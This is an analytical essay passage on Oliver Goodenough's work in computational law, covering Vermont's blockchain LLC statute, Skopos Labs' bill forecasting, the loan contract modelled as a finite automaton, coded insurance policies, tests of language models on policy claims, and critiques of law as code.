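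Legally, this is an ordinary Vermont LLC that uses blockchain for a material part of its business and chooses the special status when it registers. It may then run its governance partly or wholly through the blockchain, for example by letting a program count votes and release money. In return, the members must explain in their operating agreement how decentralised the record is and who can see it, how they will vote on changes to the software, what they will do after a security breach, and how a person joins.

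The status was meant for groups such as decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose participants make decisions by voting through software and may not know one another's names. If such a group does business without registering, a court may treat it as a partnership, and each participant can then be personally liable for all its debts. Registering as an LLC normally prevents that. The breach rule addressed a problem that had arisen in 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, the best-known early organisation of this kind, and drained about $50 million worth of its cryptocurrency. The code had worked exactly as written, and investors had no agreed procedure for responding.

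VermontBiz's *State agencies to study blockchain technology* (2018) reported that in December 2018, months after the law passed, Vermont's attorney general announced a working group of four state offices to study blockchain and decide how to deal with it. At least one organization used the law: dOrg, a collective of blockchain developers, formed a Vermont blockchain-based LLC in 2019. But other states were competing for the same companies, and in 2021 Wyoming passed a law specifically for DAOs.

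### Practice and business

In 2018 Goodenough joined Gravel & Shea, a Burlington law firm, where he concentrated on financial and legal technology, including blockchain. He could now advise clients on laws he had helped write. In VermontBiz's *Legal innovation expert Goodenough joins Gravel & Shea*, Peter Erly, a shareholder in the firm, referred to "recent blockchain legislation, for which Oliver was responsible". Goodenough claims a smaller role, listing himself as a "contributing drafter" of S.269 and as the principal author only of the report behind it.

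In 2016 Goodenough co-founded PredictGov, later Skopos Labs, which used machine learning to forecast what would happen to bills and regulations and which companies they would affect. John Nay, who led the company, described the forecasting method in a 2017 paper. He trained a model on bills from earlier Congresses, used it to estimate the chance that each bill in the next Congress would become law, and repeated this up to the Congress that ended in January 2015. The model used the words of each bill and facts about its background, such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party. For new bills, the background facts predicted the outcome better than the words did, and using both worked best.

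Forecasts of this kind are easy to overrate. Only 2,513 of the nearly 70,000 bills in Nay's data became law, so someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 96 percent of the time. A useful model has to pick out the few bills likely to pass, and customers also want to know how those bills would affect a particular industry. Predictions about those effects are harder to check, because a company's profits can change for many reasons besides a new statute.

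Investors would want such forecasts, and the business seems to have moved towards investment. Goodenough's Stanford profile describes Skopos Labs as exploring what law and policy mean "for finance and investment". His 2025 biography, also from Stanford Law School, omits Skopos Labs and instead lists Brooklyn Artificial Intelligence, the investment-management company. Skopos Labs also had its office in Brooklyn. The location, the move towards investment and Goodenough's role as co-founder suggest that Brooklyn Artificial Intelligence is Skopos Labs under a new name, or grew out of it.

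## What does he mean by saying that law is computation?

Goodenough developed his view of law as computation largely outside Vermont, at CodeX and at the Office of Financial Research, the part of the US Treasury that studies risks to the financial system.

He put the idea most simply in "Justice Holmes, Meet Dr. Turing", an essay that The Huffington Post (2015) published that May. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes had written that "the life of the law has not been logic", and Goodenough thought most American lawyers still agreed. He contrasted Holmes with the mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of the theory of computation. In that theory, a computation is any process that follows rules step by step, with or without a computer, such as an assembly line or the board game Chutes and Ladders. People can write the same computation in different ways. The rules of poker, for example, can be written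 as a page of English or as the code behind an online game. Goodenough argued that legal rules branch step by step like the board game, so a programmer can state the rules themselves in code instead of imitating what lawyers do with them. If credit card companies had to file their contracts as code, a customer could find out in seconds what three missed payments would cost.

The comparison with games is weaker than it looks. Nobody argues about whether a card is an ace, but a rule like "drive with reasonable care" requires somebody to decide what was reasonable. Goodenough conceded that some of this judgment would remain, and that "good software will stop and ask a person for guidance". That is a large concession because, even if the steps between those questions are computation, the person's answers are not.

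In a keynote at Stanford the same year, he sorted legal technology into three stages (CodeX, 2015). In the first, tools such as word processing and legal search help lawyers do their existing jobs, which "probably creates more legal work". In the second, software replaces some of those lawyers, for example by sorting documents for a lawsuit or selling wills online. In the third, it replaces much of the system, because people write the rules themselves as code. He compared this last change to the arrival of cheap printing in the nineteenth century.

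### A loan in 27 states

Flood and Goodenough (2015), in *Contract as Automaton*, tried the idea on a short loan agreement they drafted for the purpose. A bank lends $1,000 in June 2014. The borrower repays $550 on June 1, 2015 and $525 a year later. It also promises to pay its taxes on time and states that its assets exceed its liabilities. If it breaks either commitment, misses a payment or files for bankruptcy, the bank can give notice, and the borrower then has two days to fix the problem. After that, the whole remaining debt falls due.

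They restated this as a deterministic finite automaton, a model with a fixed list of states and events in which each event in each state leads to exactly one next state. It has five parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The states | 27, such as "payment 1 due" |
| Σ | The events, or "alphabet" | 20, lettered A to T |
| δ | The rule that gives the next state for each state and event | A table of 540 entries, most of them "no change" |
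| q₀ | The starting state | An agreement ready to sign |
| F | The final states | Fulfilled, cancelled or in litigation |

A loan that goes well follows the path ACFGQPR. The parties sign (A), the borrower asks for the money (C), the bank sends it (F), the first due date arrives (G), the borrower pays $550 (Q), the second date arrives (P), and the borrower pays $525 (R). If the borrower misses the first payment and does nothing about it, the path is ACFGBKOS:

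| Event | What happens | New state |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, F | Signing, request, loan | Payment 1 accruing |
| G | June 1, 2015 arrives | Payment 1 due |
| B | A day passes | Payment missed |
| K | The bank gives notice | Borrower notified |
| O | Two days pass | Both payments due at once |
| S | The borrower pays $1,075 | Contract fulfilled |

The $1,075 includes $25 in interest for a second year in which the borrower no longer has the money.

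Once a contract is in this form, a program can check whether it specifies what happens after every event in every state, and can measure how complicated the contract is. Flood and Goodenough compressed all the possible paths into a 109-character line of shorthand and found that 82 of the characters dealt with things going wrong. That fits most lawyers' experience of drafting, but the exact numbers are unreliable. Flood and Goodenough treat the shorthand as equivalent to the table, but it omits a path the table allows, in which a borrower misses a tax payment, corrects it in time and then repays the loan normally.

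### What the automaton forgets

An automaton of this kind is "memoryless", so its current state must contain everything about the past that still matters. Flood and Goodenough consider this requirement a good discipline for people who draft contracts, although their own 2017 table doesn't quite meet it.

Suppose the borrower misses a tax payment on May 31, 2015, the day before the first instalment falls due. The contract moves to a default state, where it waits for the bank's notice. June 1 passes without effect because a due date triggers nothing in that state. The bank gives notice on June 2, the borrower pays the tax on June 3, and the contract goes back to "payment 1 accruing". From there it can reach "payment 1 due" only when June 1, 2015 passes, which has already happened. A payment of $550 would now change nothing, and neither would the second due date, which counts only after the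 first instalment. The borrower owes nothing on any date unless a new default makes the whole debt due, somebody sues, or the two sides change the contract.

The written agreement has no such gap, because it sets the dates without reference to the borrower's taxes. A few extra states, such as "tax default, with payment 1 also due", would easily repair the table. Flood and Goodenough propose the same remedy for simultaneous defaults, which their model leaves out, and call that simplification cosmetic. This is nearly true for a loan this small, but each separate yes-or-no fact that must be tracked in a contract can double the number of states, so ten such facts could multiply them by 1,024.

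Goodenough later helped to write a version that avoids the problem. In *Deontics and Time in Contracts* (2023), Watt, Goodenough and Wong restated the loan in L4, a programming language for legal rules. There the duty to repay and the duty to avoid default run side by side, each with its own countdown, so correcting a default does not change the repayment dates. However, the other duties do not end when the whole debt falls due, as they should, because the three had no way to switch them off. They left that for later work.

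People outside the automaton also have to decide whether an event has occurred and know what a state means in practice. An accountant may have to make many judgments to determine whether a company's assets exceed its liabilities, but the automaton receives only a yes or a no. Flood and Goodenough acknowledge that this moves much of a contract's ambiguity into the definitions of events. One of those definitions in the 2017 paper is backwards. The event that triggers a default on the borrower's statement about its finances reads "Borrower's assets exceed its liabilities". A human reader corrects the mistake almost without noticing, but a computer applying the definition literally would put a solvent borrower in default.

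### Are contracts automata, or should they be?

Flood and Goodenough wrote that a "well-written financial contract is a finite-state machine in a formal sense." The claim depends heavily on "well-written". They suggest that a contract's distance from the model might measure how well it was drafted. On that view, a contract that doesn't fit the model is badly drafted, so it can't count as evidence against the theory. But lawyers often leave a phrase such as "reasonable efforts" vague on purpose, because agreeing on a precise rule for every case would cost more than an occasional dispute.

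*Contract as Automaton* (2015), the longer first version, held that financial contracts "are (or should be)" automata. The corresponding passage in the 2017 revision keeps only the "should", which is easier to defend. *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published the paper as *Contract as automaton* in 2021.

The method works on one invented loan, but how far it extends is still unclear from that example. Flood and Goodenough expected that representing the much longer standard agreement for derivatives this way would mainly take "time and patience". They also admitted that even an ordinary clause, such as one letting a party change its address, is hard to represent as a pure automaton, because the new address must be stored too.

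In *A Transaction Represented with Weighted Finite-State Transducers*, Holmes and Beigi (2023) applied the method to a longer contract, for a $30,000 manufacturing order, and attached the buyer's costs to each step. Their program could then find the cheapest route to any outcome. An order that goes to plan costs the buyer $30,000, and one that runs six weeks late costs $45,000. Holmes and Beigi estimated the costs themselves, and 27 sections of the contract applied only through a single state called "litigation", so the model omits most of the difficult law. Computer scientists at Newcastle University had represented contracts as finite-state machines in 2003, though Holmes and Beigi credit Flood and Goodenough as the first to do so.

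Goodenough also worked on a Legal Specification Protocol, a proposed public standard for stating legal rules in code. A CodeX working group described it in 2019. In *Representing Financial Contracts*, Flood (2017) warned that such a public good could be hard to provide and hard to separate from the private documents that people would write with it.

### Insurance, and whether to start from the words

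At CodeX, Goodenough turned to insurance. The centre's Insurance Initiative tries to convert policies into computable contracts, which are precise enough for a computer to determine whether given facts comply with them. Unlike a loan, which is mainly a sequence of events, an insurance claim is mainly a test of whether certain things are true, so he moved from automata to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

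In *Words or Code First*, a 2023 post, Goodenough asked where such a program should begin. Most projects translate the existing policy line by line. He compared this to early attempts to build a steam-powered mechanical horse, when transport needed the train and the car. He would start from the bargain that the words describe. Goodenough and Carlson (2024) developed the argument in *Words or code first* and called their view "somewhat Platonic", since it assumes that the bargain exists apart from any wording of it.

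They find the same six questions under almost every insurance policy:

1. Is the policy in effect?
2. Has the customer met any continuing conditions, such as a fire inspection or a doctor's visit?
3. Does the claim include everything the policy requires?
4. Does an exclusion rule it out?
5. How much does the insurer owe?
6. Which procedures apply, for example for notices and disputes?

Their sample policy pays a fixed sum for each day in hospital. Leaving out the amounts and procedures, its rule on coverage comes down to this:

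covered = in effect ∧ conditions met ∧ valid claim ∧ ¬(skydiving ∨ military ∨ firefighting ∨ police ∨ over the age limit)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A valid claim needs an overnight stay in an American hospital, during the policy period, because of sickness or injury. Goodenough and Carlson built a small program around this rule. One panel has switches for changing the terms, such as the age limit, and two others show the resulting policy in English and in code. A second screen takes the facts of a claim and reports whether the policy covers it and, if not, which element is missing.

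The larger benefit would come from having thousands of policies in this form. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, insurers had teams of lawyers read old policies to find out whether they covered businesses that had closed. If those policies had been coded, the insurers could have found out by querying a database.

Goodenough and Carlson also describe the advantages of translating existing text into code. Translation costs less at first, it reassures judges and company lawyers, and the original document can still prevail in a dispute. They recommend it for rules that people seldom consult. They think it probably suits existing statutes too, since a legislature would have to pass a statute again before code could replace its text.

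Their demonstration doesn't settle the matter, because they built no translated version to compare it with. The two methods are also more alike in practice than the horse analogy implies. The lawyer on the team began by listing the relevant facts from the written policy, and Flood and Goodenough had likewise started from a loan agreement in English.

### Duties as payoffs

In the 2023 post, Goodenough also made his clearest remark on what legal rules are for. He wrote that law turns moral duties into "actionable if/then propositions" that alter people's payoffs through penalties, damages and coercion, "and not by making people feel bad". This is mechanism design applied to law in general. It also explains why the loan table lists only the consequences of paying and of not paying, with no statement that the borrower *must* pay.

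Holmes had similarly recommended that lawyers look at law from the point of view of a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this leaves out people who treat a rule as a reason to act, and that it blurs the difference between a fine and a tax. Both take money from a person for doing something, but only a fine means that the person did wrong. The loan table likewise doesn't distinguish a borrower who breaks a promise from one who chooses a more expensive way to repay.

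Goodenough was less strict about this in the L4 paper, published the same year. L4 uses the words MUST, MAY and SHANT, which Watt and colleagues defended as closer to the way people think about contracts. They treated each word as shorthand for a chain of events and consequences, which is consistent with his theory but allows for the possibility that users may find the theory unnatural.

### Language models

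In 2015 Flood and Goodenough had little enthusiasm for software that learns to read existing contracts, because they thought it would carry over the flaws of legal prose. By 2024 Goodenough and Carlson were more welcoming. They expected large language models to help list the relevant facts and perhaps draft the logic, with people checking the results, but wrote that the models were "not yet a replacement for a code-native utility". They were writing about the chatbots of 2023, when New York lawyers got into trouble for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Their other reason, which is less dated, was that they wanted a fixed program at the core of the system, so that nobody would have to rely on a model's reading of the contract each time a question came up.

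Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), some of them based at CodeX, tested this combination in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*. They gave seven models a simplified hospital policy and nine claims. When asked directly whether the policy covered each claim, five of the models got seven of the nine right every time. When the models had to turn the policy and claims into logic code first, six of them did worse, with average scores between 41 and 73 percent. The seventh, OpenAI's o1-preview, stayed near 89 percent.

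The team then gave four models a list of the facts that any claim would contain. Three of them wrote code that judged all nine claims correctly in every trial. This supports Goodenough's view that an expert should work out the structure first. But the claims in this round were also already written in code, so the models no longer had to decide how to describe what had happened, a step that had caused many of the earlier mistakes. Two fertility benefits from a real Stanford student health plan were harder. OpenAI's o1 scored 95 and 87 percent on them, and the others scored between 37 and 72 percent. In one attempt, GPT-4o included a rule that changed at age 40 but missed another that changed at 39.

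All these models are long out of date, and so is the January 2024 version of ChatGPT that *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested on four legal statements. The author noticed three of the model's failures only while preparing the paper for publication. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, but someone who understands the bargain still has to check that working code states it correctly.

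### Objections to law as code

Some critics object to legal automation even when the code is correct. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued in "A Rule of Persons, Not Machines" (2019) that in a legitimate legal order, a human being must give people reasons, in language, and take responsibility for them. He accepted that software can apply clear rules to clear facts, but thought that due process and appeals depend on forms of communication that code can't reproduce. COHUBICOL, a Brussels research project on computational law led by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, was more concerned about what she called "freezing the future". A programmer has to fix a rule's meaning in advance, whereas a written rule stays open to argument when an unforeseen case comes up.

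Goodenough and Carlson cite neither, but Goodenough's work contains partial replies. His software would stop and ask a person about doubtful points, and in the loan model any lawsuit moves the contract from the automaton to a New York court. He and Carlson also expect automated rules to be more predictable and easier for ordinary people to understand. These replies are fairly convincing for a hospital policy, where thousands of customers ask the same few questions.

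They are less convincing for unusual cases, because software stops to ask a question only where someone foresaw a doubt. One of the nine claims in the 2025 test came from a police officer whose son had bitten him on the ankle while he was off duty. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service. This one did not, so the policy covers it. But if a programmer has written the exclusion to check the claimant's job instead of the cause of the injury, the program will reject the claim without raising a question.

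Goodenough and Carlson acknowledge dangers. An intrusive government or an exploitative business could turn automated law against individuals, and easier drafting could lead people to write even more complicated rules. They think laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation can help, but only as far as the public and its institutions are willing to enforce them. They leave the full weighing of benefits and harms to others, but say that automation appears inevitable and is probably good on balance. This is a thin defence, because critics are asking which parts of law should be automated at all.

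Fixed meaning is also a bigger problem when a contract is first written in code than when it is translated into code. When the original text prevails, a judge can use it to correct the program. Goodenough and Carlson see advantages in making code the "canonical form" of the bargain, which would remove that check. If the parties to the $1,000 loan had agreed that the 2017 table would prevail over the words, a borrower three days late with its taxes could have kept the money until somebody sued. American courts can correct a contract that misstates what both sides agreed, but they would need evidence from outside the code, and most of it would be in words.
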